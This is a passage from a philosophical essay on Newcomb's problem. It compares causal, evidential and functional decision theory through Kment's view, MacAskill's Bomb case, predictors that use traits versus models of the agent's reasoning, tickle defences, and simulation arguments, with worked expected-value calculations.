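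so she should still one-box, by a margin of $998,000. To justify switching to two-boxing, she would have to reject this way of averaging or admit that she had no good reason to one-box in the first place.

The argument that infallibility makes no difference requires only that a person make the same choice with both predictors. Suppose she would take one box with the perfect predictor but two with the 99 percent predictor. A believer in EDT will tell her to take one box in both cases, and a believer in CDT will tell her to take two in both.

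### Kment's middle view

Kment thinks the difference depends on whether facts beyond the agent's influence, such as the past and the laws of nature, determine what she will do. He too denies that it depends on certainty about the predictor. He starts from a bet that Ahmed devised, which involves no predictor.

An agent is certain of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together guarantee everything that happens. She can raise her arm or keep it down. Her winnings depend on whether the laws and the state of the universe at noon yesterday guaranteed that she would raise it.

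| | Past and laws guarantee that her arm stays down | Past and laws guarantee that she raises it |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| She keeps it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Raising the arm pays $9 more in each column, and nothing the agent does now affects the past or the laws, so Carl would raise his. But if he raises it, the past and the laws must have guaranteed that he would, and he loses $1. If he keeps it down, they must have guaranteed that instead, and he wins $1. The other two outcomes are impossible. Ahmed and Kment conclude that the agent should keep her arm down.

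Kment thinks that Carl goes wrong by considering worlds that he knows are not actual. Kment argues that a deliberating agent must accept every fact that her decision does not causally affect, including the fact that the past and the laws guarantee whichever act she performs. When Carl gives weight to the $10 prize, he imagines raising his arm even though the past and the laws guarantee that he won't. Kment calls this sort of reflection wishful thinking.

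The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction and a box filled to match it. The past and the laws, together with one-boxing, then entail that she gets $1,000,000, and together with two-boxing they entail that she gets $1,000. Kment therefore recommends one-boxing. This reasoning would not apply if she were certain only that the prediction is correct.

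His general rule is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that the decision leaves unaffected. If those facts determine the agent's act, only one act passes this test. To assume that one-boxing passes it is to assume that she one-boxes, so the rule gives the same result as EDT. If they leave both acts open, the assumption tells her nothing new, and the rule gives the same result as CDT. An agent who is unsure takes a weighted average:

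$$U(A) = w \times \mathrm{EDT\ value} + (1-w) \times \mathrm{CDT\ value}$$

The EDT value is what act *A* is worth if facts beyond the agent's influence determine whether she does it, and the CDT value is what *A* is worth if they don't. The weight *w* is the probability she assigns to those facts determining whether she does *A*, given that they leave *A* possible.

In Kment's example, the predictor is 99 percent accurate and the agent considers one box equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is certain that they don't, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. An agent with the first belief should one-box even though the predictor sometimes errs, and an agent with the second should two-box even if she is sure that the prediction is correct.

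Under Kment's rule, very little belief in determinism is enough to favour one-boxing. Suppose that the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that her other estimates are the same whether or not determinism is true. Let *d* be her probability that facts beyond her influence determine her choice. The weight *w* is then *d*/(2 − *d*), a little over half of *d* when *d* is small. It is less than *d* because one-boxing is certain to be possible if nothing determines her choice, but has only an even chance of being possible if something does. One-boxing comes out ahead when 980,000*w* exceeds 1,000, which happens when *d* is above about 0.2 percent.

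Teddy Seidenfeld and Ahmed have objected to views that distinguish so sharply between determinism and something very close to it. Kment's version of their objection imagines an agent who is certain that the past gives one of her two acts a 99 percent chance of happening. She then becomes certain that the chance is 99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent, and so on. At every stage, Kment values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. When she finally becomes certain that the past determines her act, the values jump to $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

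He replies that the jump follows from two reasonable assumptions. The first is that the value of each act depends on how likely the box is to be full. The second is that she should assess each act on the assumption that the facts it doesn't affect leave it possible. As long as both acts have some chance of happening, she learns nothing from that assumption, and the probability of a full box stays at 50 percent. Once the past determines everything, assuming that one-boxing is possible amounts to assuming that she one-boxes, and the probability becomes 99 percent.

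This explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump implausible may see the explanation as a reason to reject the second assumption. The jump also occurs in fewer cases than the objection suggests. If the agent's confidence in determinism rises gradually from zero, the weighted average changes gradually too. The values jump only when she moves from certainty that the past almost settles her choice to certainty that the past completely settles it.

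James Joyce treats bets on the past differently. He holds that if the past and the laws of nature leave only one act possible, the agent has no choice to make, so she should deliberate as though they leave both acts open. Kment doubts this, because the past might determine her act by determining that she genuinely decides to perform it. He also imagines an agent who is very confident of determinism and must bet on it or against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win the dollar, but it is hard to believe that a rational agent would do that.

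### A bomb in the box

Fiona one-boxes against both a perfect predictor and a 99 percent accurate one, for the same reason. But if the predictor has even a tiny error rate, an agent could see that it was wrong about what she is about to do, which is impossible with a perfect predictor. The philosopher William MacAskill uses this possibility to argue against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

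An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one of them. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to find out which box she would choose. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it predicted she would take Right and so put the bomb in Left.

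In MacAskill's example, the agent is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her actions again, so there is no reason to look beyond this one choice.

Carl takes Right because taking Left would cause his death. Eve takes Right too. She knows that the bomb is there, so the news that she had taken Left would be the news that she was about to burn. Fiona takes Left. She asks what would follow if her decision function returned Left in exactly this situation, with the bomb and the note in front of her. The simulation would then have returned Left as well, the predictor would not have planted a bomb, and she would have saved $100. (If she thought that she might herself be the simulation, she would have another reason to take Left.)

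If the predictor were perfect, an agent who takes Left could never find a bomb there, and Fiona's supporters could dismiss the case as impossible. With a predictor that fails one time in a trillion trillion, the case is possible but extremely unlikely.

### The failure rate Fiona can accept

Fiona would take Left only if the predictor were accurate enough. Let *e* be the predictor's failure rate and *L* the loss she would suffer from the bomb, in dollars. She is choosing what her decision function will return if she sees a bomb in Left. If she doesn't see one, she takes Left and pays nothing, whatever she would have done with a bomb there.

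If her function returns Left, the predictor predicts this with probability 1 − *e* and doesn't plant a bomb, so she loses nothing. With probability *e*, it wrongly predicts Right and plants the bomb, so she loses *L*. Her expected loss is *eL*.

If her function returns Right, then with probability 1 − *e* the predictor foresees this and plants the bomb, and she pays $100 to avoid it. With probability *e*, it wrongly expects Left and plants no bomb, so she takes the empty box for free. Her expected loss is $100 × (1 − *e*).

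FDT therefore recommends Left when

$$eL < 100(1-e)$$

| Failure rate | FDT takes Left if the loss is below |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $99,900 |
| 1 in a million | about $100 million |
| 1 in a billion | about $100 billion |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about $10²⁶ |

The last figure is roughly a trillion times the world's annual output, and at MacAskill's failure rate Fiona would risk a loss of that size to save $100. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, she would take Left only if the bomb did less than $9,900 in harm. If she valued her life at $10 million, she would take Left only if the predictor failed less than about once in 100,000 times.

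In Newcomb's problem, a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough for Fiona to take one box, because she gives up a thousand dollars for a chance at a million. In Bomb, she risks her life to save $100, so FDT's recommendation there, which makes the theory look worst, depends on a far more reliable predictor than its more appealing recommendation in Newcomb's problem.

### Known outcomes and prior odds

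MacAskill objects that Fiona has no need to calculate anything. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows for certain what state the world is in, and what each act would bring her, should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. An agent who knows that the bomb is in Left can either burn to death or pay $100, and FDT recommends burning to death. MacAskill considers this worse than any of the strange recommendations that CDT and EDT make in other cases.

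MacAskill has two replies to those who might object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, even of a bomb in plain sight. The first is that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and the second is that one could restate the principle for near-certainty. The second seems enough, because even if there were a one-in-a-million chance that the bomb was a dud, Left would still be a terrible choice for anyone who judged it by what she could see.

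Defenders of FDT dispute the principle itself. They hold that one should judge a choice by the odds at the start of the problem, before the agent learns how things went for her. By those odds, someone who would take Left even on seeing a bomb will almost certainly never see one, and will save the $100 that someone who would take Right will almost certainly have to pay. On this view, an agent who sees the bomb and objects to taking Left is like a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was foolish.

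The two sides also disagree about what counts as part of the problem. If someone told the agent only that Left was deadly and Right cost $100, Carl and Eve would treat the case the same as Bomb, because the history doesn't matter to them once they know the contents. Fiona would see a different problem and take Right. Game theorists draw a similar distinction when they represent a problem as a tree of possible events and choices. FDT recommends the plan with the best average result over the whole tree, even if part of the plan would be disastrous at a branch the agent is very unlikely to reach. CDT requires the plan to be the best available from each branch onwards, including the unlikely one.

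The comparison with the gambler is imperfect. He has already lost his money when he complains, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost but hasn't yet paid, and who could walk away without anyone knowing. People usually think such a gambler should pay, but largely because he promised someone he would. The agent in Bomb made no promise, and there is nobody left she could owe one to.

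Given the prior odds, it is good to be disposed to take Left. Even Carl would bind himself to taking Left before the predictor ran its simulation, just as he would promise in advance to one-box. But to show that the agent should take Left after seeing the bomb, a defender of FDT must also claim that whatever makes a disposition best makes it right to act on it, even in the rare case where doing so leads to disaster. Guaranteed Payoffs contradicts that claim, so neither side can refute the other by appealing to its own principle.

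Nobody in a real situation could be as sure of the predictor as the story requires. Suppose that, before looking into the boxes, Fiona thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud who had tossed a coin. She would then put the failure rate at about 1 in 2,000, and would take Left only if the bomb would cost her less than $199,900. With her life at stake, she would pay the $100 and take Right, as Carl and Eve do.

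## Predicting from traits and predicting from a model of the agent's reasoning

Two predictors might each recognize 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers, one by looking up the agent's nationality and the other by modeling how she is likely to reason about the boxes. Carl, who follows CDT, takes both boxes from either predictor. Eve, who follows EDT, takes one box from either if she knows only their accuracy. Fiona, who follows FDT, takes both boxes from the predictor that looks up her nationality and one box from the predictor that models her reasoning. Her choice depends on the predictor's source of information as well as its accuracy.

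Philosophers who don't accept FDT have also thought the predictor's method important. Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the standard arguments for taking one box and for taking two are both incomplete, and that considering how the predictor works leads to a fuller argument that supports a form of CDT. Fiona has a more basic reason to need the method, since she can't draw her graph without it.

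### Nationality, paint and genes

MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor can forecast a choice without running or representing the agent's decision function. For example, if Scots tended to one-box and the English tended to two-box, the predictor could go by the agent's nationality. It could also rely on her past behaviour, or paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind.

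To illustrate the nationality case with invented numbers, suppose 500 Scots and 500 English people play, and the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and nobody else.

| | One-boxers | Their average winnings | Two-boxers | Their average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scots | 400 | $1,000,000 | 100 | $1,001,000 |
| English | 100 | $0 | 400 | $1,000 |
| Everyone | 500 | $800,000 | 500 | $201,000 |

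The bottom row looks the same as the record of any predictor that is right 80 percent of the time, but within each nation two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers.

Fiona asks what else would be different if her decision function returned one-boxing. If she is English, she would still be English, and the predictor would still leave the box empty. If she is Scottish, the box would be full whatever her function returned. What matters to her is the functional gap:

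$$P(\text{full}\mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{FDT}=\text{one-box})) - P(\text{full}\mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{FDT}=\text{two-box}))$$

She one-boxes when this gap, multiplied by the prize in the opaque box, exceeds the $1,000 in the visible box. Here the gap is zero, so she takes both boxes, as Carl does.

Even if Scots one-boxed because their schools taught FDT, a Scottish Fiona should take both the full box and the thousand dollars, because the predictor looks only at passports and she can see that two-boxing would not change hers. If every Scot reasoned this way, the predictor would be wrong about all of them, so it can stay accurate only while most Scots don't.

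Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on MacAskill's draft, thinks some dependence might remain even here, because there is presumably a reason why Scots behave as they do. Suppose 10 percent of them grew up with a particular fairy tale, and the tale helps explain why one of them, the agent, two-boxes. If she imagines her own reasoning leading to one-boxing instead, perhaps she should imagine the rest of that 10 percent one-boxing too. That would change the statistics behind the prediction, though Demski notes that it might not change them enough to alter the prediction.

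With the usual stakes, however, if the agent thinks the shift has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the prediction from two-boxing to one-boxing, that chance is worth more to her than the visible $1,000. The functional gap is therefore exactly zero only if her reasoning makes no difference to the predictor's statistics, even through other people who reason as she does.

The painted box is an odder case because the predictor has influenced the choice as well as forecasting it. If Fiona's function returned one-boxing, her favourite colour would still be green and the predictor would still have expected her to give in, so the functional gap is zero and she takes both boxes. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) separates predictors that genuinely predict a decision from those that make their predictions come true by interfering with it. It argues that choices under genetic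 influence are equivalent to cases of interference, and that causal and epistemic decision theories, when properly qualified, disagree only about genuine prediction.

In the genetic version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor tests the agent for a gene that is correlated with two-boxing. Suppose the test predicts people's choices with 99.9 percent accuracy, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. If Eve doesn't know whether she has the gene, one-boxing has an expected value of $999,000 for her, and two-boxing only $2,000. Fiona treats the gene like the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. She would have the same gene whatever her decision function returned, so she takes both boxes and hopes the test didn't find the gene for two-boxing.

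A gene this powerful would probably have to affect how people reason, and it might even determine which decision function a person has. Fiona's graph would then have an arrow from the gene to her reasoning. But when she sets the output of her function, she recalculates only what lies downstream, just as Carl does when he sets his act, so she has no more control over the gene than he does.

Suppose the predictor is instead an acquaintance who knows how Fiona thinks, tries to follow her reasoning, and is right only 60 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens the prediction's dependence on the agent's decision without removing it. If Fiona's function returned two-boxing, someone retracing its steps would be more likely to arrive at two-boxing too. If all of the acquaintance's success comes from retracing those steps, the functional gap is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2.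 One-boxing is then worth an expected $600,000 to Fiona and two-boxing $401,000. She therefore one-boxes, although she two-boxes when the predictor is a genetic test that is almost never wrong.

The words "if all" matter because people who judge character also rely on accents, occupations and other traits, and accuracy from those traits doesn't count towards the functional gap.

### A promise made before the predictor looks

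Nozick challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases in which a gene causes both a choice and a bad outcome. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which describes a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky answers by appealing to precommitment, as he and Soares later did for the smoking lesion. A causal decision theorist would commit in advance to one-boxing, but not to avoiding an act that is merely correlated with a bad gene.

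The corresponding test for a predictor is whether a binding resolution by the agent would have changed its prediction. The agent must make the resolution before the predictor gathers its information, which may be long before it fills the box. If the predictor scanned her brain last year and filled the box this morning, a resolution she made last night came too late to affect the prediction.

An Englishwoman who binds herself to one-box is still English, so the predictor that looks at passports still leaves her opaque box empty. Her commitment would not change the result of a genetic test either, or her favourite colour, which the predictor with a paintbrush knows. But the shrewd acquaintance might well notice that she had become unable to take both boxes. In these cases, asking whether a commitment would change the prediction gives the same answer as Fiona's graph.

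Yudkowsky also devised a hidden-trait case, Newcomb's Soda, with the same stakes as the original problem. Participants in a double-blind trial drink one of two sodas, then choose an ice cream. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Participants receive $1,000,000 if they drank the soda that creates a desire for chocolate, and $1,000 if they choose vanilla ice cream. Half get each soda, and 90 percent of previous participants chose the flavour their soda made them desire.

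When Eve stands in front of the ice cream, chocolate is worth $900,000 to her and vanilla $101,000, so she chooses chocolate. But if she could bind herself before drinking the soda, she would choose vanilla. A commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. Carl has a similar change of mind in Newcomb's problem. Fiona one-boxes and eats vanilla, and she would have bound herself to do both.

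Yudkowsky tried the two problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem, with the accuracy set at 90 percent in both. One two-boxed and chose vanilla. The other three one-boxed and settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate first. Four friends are very weak evidence about people in general, but the combination of one-boxing and choosing vanilla is relevant to Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh evidential and causal considerations against each other. Because the two problems have the same probabilities and the same money at stake on each side, any fixed weighting that favours one-boxing also favours chocolate.

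*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* defends the evidential answer except when the agent knows that the soda and the ice cream were connected and the earlier participants didn't. If they did know, they faced her choice with her information, and most of those who got the million still ate chocolate. That makes it hard for her to dismiss the statistics as being about other people, and gives Eve a good reason to trust the 90 percent figure. It doesn't show that Fiona's reasoning has any bearing on which soda she drank, since the trial assigned the sodas by a pseudo-random procedure.

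The precommitment test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a predictor checks a public register of binding contracts and expects one-boxing from anyone who has signed a contract to one-box and two-boxing from everyone else. Signing a contract would have changed the prediction, but an agent who hasn't signed one can't change it by reasoning her way to one-boxing now. Yudkowsky's argument avoids this problem by requiring that agents fare equally well whether they settled on an act long ago or on the spot. The predictor in the usual story meets that condition because it foresees both kinds of decision equally well.

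Past conduct is the borderline case. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on what the agent did in ten earlier Newcomb games. A resolution she made yesterday would not have changed that record. If she had resolved before the first game to one-box every time, she would have changed all ten entries and today's prediction. A resolution made equally early but covering only today's game would have changed neither the record nor the prediction. So the result of the test depends on when she makes the resolution and how many games it covers.

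FDT's own question about past conduct is no easier to answer. Fiona used the same decision function in the earlier games, but with different beliefs and observations. Her variable for today's output is defined by her current information, which now includes her memories of those games. Strictly, then, her earlier choices were outputs for other inputs, and she can imagine a different output today while holding them fixed. Yet if she has always reasoned from the same considerations, it is strange to imagine that they lead to two-boxing today but led to one-boxing ten times before. Whether she one-boxes depends on whether her graph holds the earlier choices fixed or lets them vary with today's output. A predictor that relies on her record of returning lost wallets also falls between using a mere correlation and using a model, but the case for a shared output is much weaker there, and the record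 looks more like an ordinary trait.

### When the agent knows the trait

Eve's choice depends partly on what she knows about herself. If she is English and knows that the predictor goes by nationality, she already knows that the opaque box is empty. Learning that she had one-boxed would not be good news about the box, so she takes both boxes. In the terms statisticians use, her nationality *T* screens off her choice from the contents of the box:

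$$P(\text{full}\mid \text{one-box}, T)=P(\text{full}\mid \text{two-box}, T)$$

Once she knows *T* and knows that the predictor relies on it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. If all she knows about the predictor is that it is right 80 percent of the time, knowing her own nationality leaves her evidential gap at 0.6.

In Yudkowsky's medical example, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although the gum protects them a little. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of gum-chewers die, compared with 99 percent of the others. Among people without it, 8 percent of gum-chewers die, compared with 11 percent of the others. Eve might avoid gum before a genetic test, just as she avoids smoking, but after the test she would chew it whatever the result.

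The tickle defence extends this idea to traits that nobody has tested for, as in Eells's argument about the smoker who notices her own craving. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, credits the defence to Richard Jeffrey as well as Eells. In Eells's notation, *CC* is the common cause, *A* is the act, and *R* describes what the agent believes and wants. The defence needs the following to hold:

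$$\Pr(CC \mid A\ \&\ R)=\Pr(CC \mid {\sim}A\ \&\ R)$$

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* raises a difficulty about agents who don't always do what they choose. An agent's beliefs and desires might screen off her choice from the gene without screening off what she does. If the gene also made people's hands slip, for instance, a slip would still be evidence of the gene.

Another difficulty is that an agent may not feel any tickle. The desires in Newcomb's Soda are unconscious, so participants can't detect them. Eells answered with the metatickle defence, in which the agent reaches a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, reconsiders, and repeats until her decision stops changing. *metatickles and ratificationism* quotes his claim that EDT gives correct advice to someone who monitors her deliberation in this way. Yudkowsky objects that the process may never end.

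The metatickle defence also applies to predictors that model the agent. Once Eve has nearly finished deliberating, she may know almost all the information the predictor had, so her act gives her very little further evidence about the prediction. Eells concluded that an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that his procedure drives Eve's probability of one-boxing towards zero.

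José Luis Bermúdez reaches a similar conclusion about realistic cases. In *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow reports Bermúdez’s view that an agent in such a case can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. Her choice then provides no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT and CDT give the same advice.

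Philosophers still dispute how widely the tickle defence works. Eells at first assumed that once we know a common cause, learning about one of its effects gives us no further evidence about the others. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (2022, first published in 1986), Eells and Sober defend EDT without that assumption. Huttegger notes that philosophers have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue against the tickle defence, and he offers other models in which it succeeds, though he calls his proposal modest.

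A worked example shows how much self-knowledge Eve needs at the usual stakes. Suppose that half of all people have a one-boxing gene, that 80 percent of people act in line with their genes, and that the predictor reads the gene without error. Before choosing, Eve has some evidence about which gene she has, perhaps from noticing her own inclinations. If that evidence leaves the link between gene and act unchanged, Bayes's rule gives these figures:

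| Eve's confidence that she has the one-boxing gene | Full box given one-boxing | Full box given two-boxing | Value of the evidential gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | $600,000 |
| 90% | 0.973 | 0.692 | about $281,000 |
| 99% | 0.9975 | 0.9612 | about $36,300 |
| 99.9% | 0.99975 | 0.99601 | about $3,700 |
| 99.99% | 0.999975 | 0.999600 | about $375 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | $0 |

Eve gives up $1,000 by one-boxing, so she switches to two-boxing only when she is about 99.97 percent sure which gene she has. People are usually this certain of their nationality, but few could be this certain of a hidden disposition from introspection alone. With smaller stakes, she would need less certainty.

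If the agent knows what the predictor relies on, the three theories advise as follows.

| What the predictor relies on | Does the prediction depend on the decision function? | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her nationality | No, unless her reasoning affects the national statistics | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box |
| Her love of green | No | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box |
| Earlier choices that she remembers | Unclear | Two-box | Two-box if the record settles the prediction | Depends on her graph |
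| A gene she can't detect | No | Two-box | One-box | Two-box |
| A rough model of her reasoning | Yes, in part | Two-box | One-box, unless the metatickle defence succeeds | One-box |

Apart from the case of past conduct, EDT and FDT clearly disagree only about the hidden gene. Demski would call this an evidential Newcomb problem that isn't a functional one, and he thinks it is reasonable for FDT to two-box in such cases.

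### Part trait, part model

Predictors may also combine the two kinds of information. A human judge might rely on first impressions for most people and think harder about the occasional person who puzzles her. The functional gap for such a mixture is easy to calculate, though the following figures are only an illustration, since neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor MacAskill works through one.

If a predictor always uses a hidden trait and correctly predicts 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers, its evidential gap is 0.6 and its functional gap is zero. Eve therefore one-boxes and Fiona two-boxes.

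Now suppose that in a tenth of cases, chosen at random, the predictor instead builds a model of the agent's reasoning that is right 99 percent of the time. The agent can't tell which method it has used on her. The functional gap becomes

$$0.1\times(0.99-0.01)+0.9\times 0=0.098$$

The evidential gap counts both methods:

$$0.1\times 0.98+0.9\times 0.6=0.638$$

The predictor's overall accuracy has risen only from 80 percent to 81.9 percent, but Fiona now one-boxes, because a functional gap of 0.098 is worth $98,000 to her and the visible box holds only $1,000. If the opaque box's prize were $10,000 instead of $1 million, the same gap would be worth $980, so she would take both boxes.

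| Prize in the opaque box | Value of the evidential gap | Value of the functional gap | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $638,000 | $98,000 | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| $10,000 | $6,380 | $980 | Two-box | One-box | Two-box |

The same calculation applies when Fiona doesn't know what kind of predictor she is facing. Let *m* be her probability that it has a 99 percent accurate model of her reasoning, and suppose that otherwise it predicts from a trait. The functional gap is then 0.98*m*. With a million at stake, she one-boxes if *m* is greater than about 1 in 980. If the model is only 60 percent accurate, the threshold rises to 1 in 200.

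MacAskill claims that FDT would recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, which he thinks removes much of the motivation for the theory. He may be right that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve a model of the agent's reasoning. But if Fiona knows only that a predictor has a good record, she will seldom be 99.9 percent sure that it has no such model, and if she is any less sure, she will usually one-box for a million dollars. To one-box for $10,000, she would need to think there was at least a 10 percent chance that the predictor had modelled her accurately.

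## Predictors that simulate the agent

The most thorough way to model someone's reasoning is to make a complete copy of the person and see what the copy does. A prediction made this way would depend as closely as possible on the agent's decision function, but it may not bring out the difference between CDT and FDT, because Carl, who follows CDT, may also have a reason to one-box. If the copy's experiences are just like the agent's, Carl can't tell which of the two he is, and the copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

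### A causal reason to take one box

In the LessWrong post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the predictor scans the agent and simulates her. It falsely tells the simulated agent that it has already made its prediction, and sees what she chooses. It then fills the real box or leaves it empty before the real agent chooses. The simulated choice causes the prediction, so the real choice doesn't have to affect the past.

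Let *c* be the agent's credence that she is the simulation. If she is, one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the real agent's winnings. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her $1,000, as it always has for Carl. Assuming that she values the real agent's money as her own, CDT recommends one-boxing when

$$c\times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1-c)\times 1{,}000$$

One-boxing comes out ahead when *c* is above 1/1001 (just under 0.001). At *c* = 1/2 it is worth $500,000 against $500 for two-boxing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) report this lead of $499,500 in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

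The LessWrong post also starts from *c* = 1/2, but it calculates the full expected winnings. If the agent is the simulation, she considers her real counterpart equally likely to take one box or two. If she is the real agent, she considers the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty.

| | If she is the simulation | If she is the real agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
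| Two-boxing | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

The lead is again $499,500. Different guesses about the counterpart or the box would shift both figures in a column by the same amount, so the lead wouldn't change.

A commenter on the post compares not knowing which of two people one is to a more familiar kind of ignorance. Someone might know from family lore that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. CDT can handle that kind of ignorance as it handles any other.

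The argument goes back at least to 2005, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it on his blog. The statistician Radford Neal included it in a 2006 paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. His *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) uses it to argue that CDT is right about every version of Newcomb's problem. Neal thinks only a simulation of people's thoughts could predict their choices almost perfectly. Carl should therefore one-box if the predictor is nearly infallible, and two-box if it does moderately well by sorting people into categories.

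### Whether she could be the simulation

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies to an attack on FDT that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published in June 2026. One of his objections is that he knows he isn't a simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation is not.

Neal's argument relies on functionalism, which implies that a process working in the same way as a person's mind would have the same experiences. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept the stipulation, but it won't help her win the million dollars. Suppose she reasons that she is conscious, so she must be real and should take both boxes. An accurate simulation goes through the same steps and arrives at two-boxing, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, even though she is right that she is real. If the simulation doesn't go through those steps because it isn't conscious, it doesn't reason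 as she does, and the predictor has no reason to rely on it.

She doesn't have to be confident of functionalism for the causal argument to work. If she gives it a probability *h*, and thinks she would be equally likely to be either agent if it were true, then *c* is *h*/2, so she should one-box if *h* is above about 0.2 percent.

The simulated agent also needs the same evidence as the real one. Suppose the real room has a window and the simulated room doesn't, and Carl knows this. He would take one box in the simulation and both in reality, and leave with $1,001,000. To remain accurate, the predictor has to prevent him from telling the rooms apart. One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* infers that the real agent can't use anything she sees as evidence that she is real, because the simulated agent would see it too. Even if the predictor assured her that she was real, this wouldn't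 help if it told the simulated agent the same thing.

But in the story, the prediction has already been made. Barnett reports in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that James Joyce considers it part of the definition of Newcomb's problem that the agent believes her choice won't affect the prediction. If Joyce is right, an agent who suspects that she is the simulation faces a different problem, and Carl can one-box there without changing his mind about Newcomb's. Neal recognizes this worry, and his conclusion about simulators holds only if the scenario is accepted as legitimate. Joyce's condition is demanding, though, because at the usual stakes the agent can ignore the causal argument for one-boxing only if she is more than 99.9 percent sure that she isn't a simulation, even though the predictor may be able to simulate her.

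### Whose money it is

The simulated agent never gets to spend the million, because the predictor ends the simulation once she has chosen and the money goes to her real counterpart. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that she would want her counterpart to do well, and admits that the argument may fail here.

A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses MacAskill's Bomb case to explain how the simulation argument could fail. Someone "selfish in an indexical way" cares only about whoever she herself turns out to be. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because she is about to disappear anyway. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death, so she takes Right. In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of selfishness leads Carl back to two-boxing, since he gains nothing from either choice if he is the simulation and an extra $1,000 from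 two-boxing if he is real. Bentham's Bulldog similarly objects that if he were the simulated algorithm, he would care about himself and not about the version of him in the real world.

This selfishness has to be almost total to change the recommendation. If a dollar for her counterpart is worth *w* times as much to the agent as a dollar for herself, she should one-box when

$$c\times w\times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1-c)\times 1{,}000$$

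At *c* = 1/2, *w* needs to be only a little above 0.001. Someone who would give up $1 so that her counterpart could have $900 cares enough. Most people would probably care at least that much about someone who shares their memories, family and plans. Some would deny that the counterpart is another person.

The commenter who raised the point about Bomb adds that updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, can't represent indexically selfish preferences. UDT assigns values to whole histories of the world, without marking anyone in them as "me". If FDT works the same way, Fiona has to care about her copies, but she doesn't need to care about them to one-box. Even if she assumed she was the real agent, she would reason that if her decision function returned one-boxing, the simulation would too, and her own box would be full.

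Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument, the agent influences either her physical choice or the prediction, depending on whether she is the physical agent or the simulation. Under theories like FDT, by contrast, she treats her decision as influencing both at once.

### Occasional simulations and multiple simulations

A predictor that simulates people doesn't have to be highly accurate. Cooper and colleagues describe one that is right 75 percent of the time. It tosses a coin, simulates the agent if the coin lands tails, and randomly decides whether to fill the box if it lands heads. The agent's credence that she is the simulation then depends on how one resolves a dispute best known from the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening, and ask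 her how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

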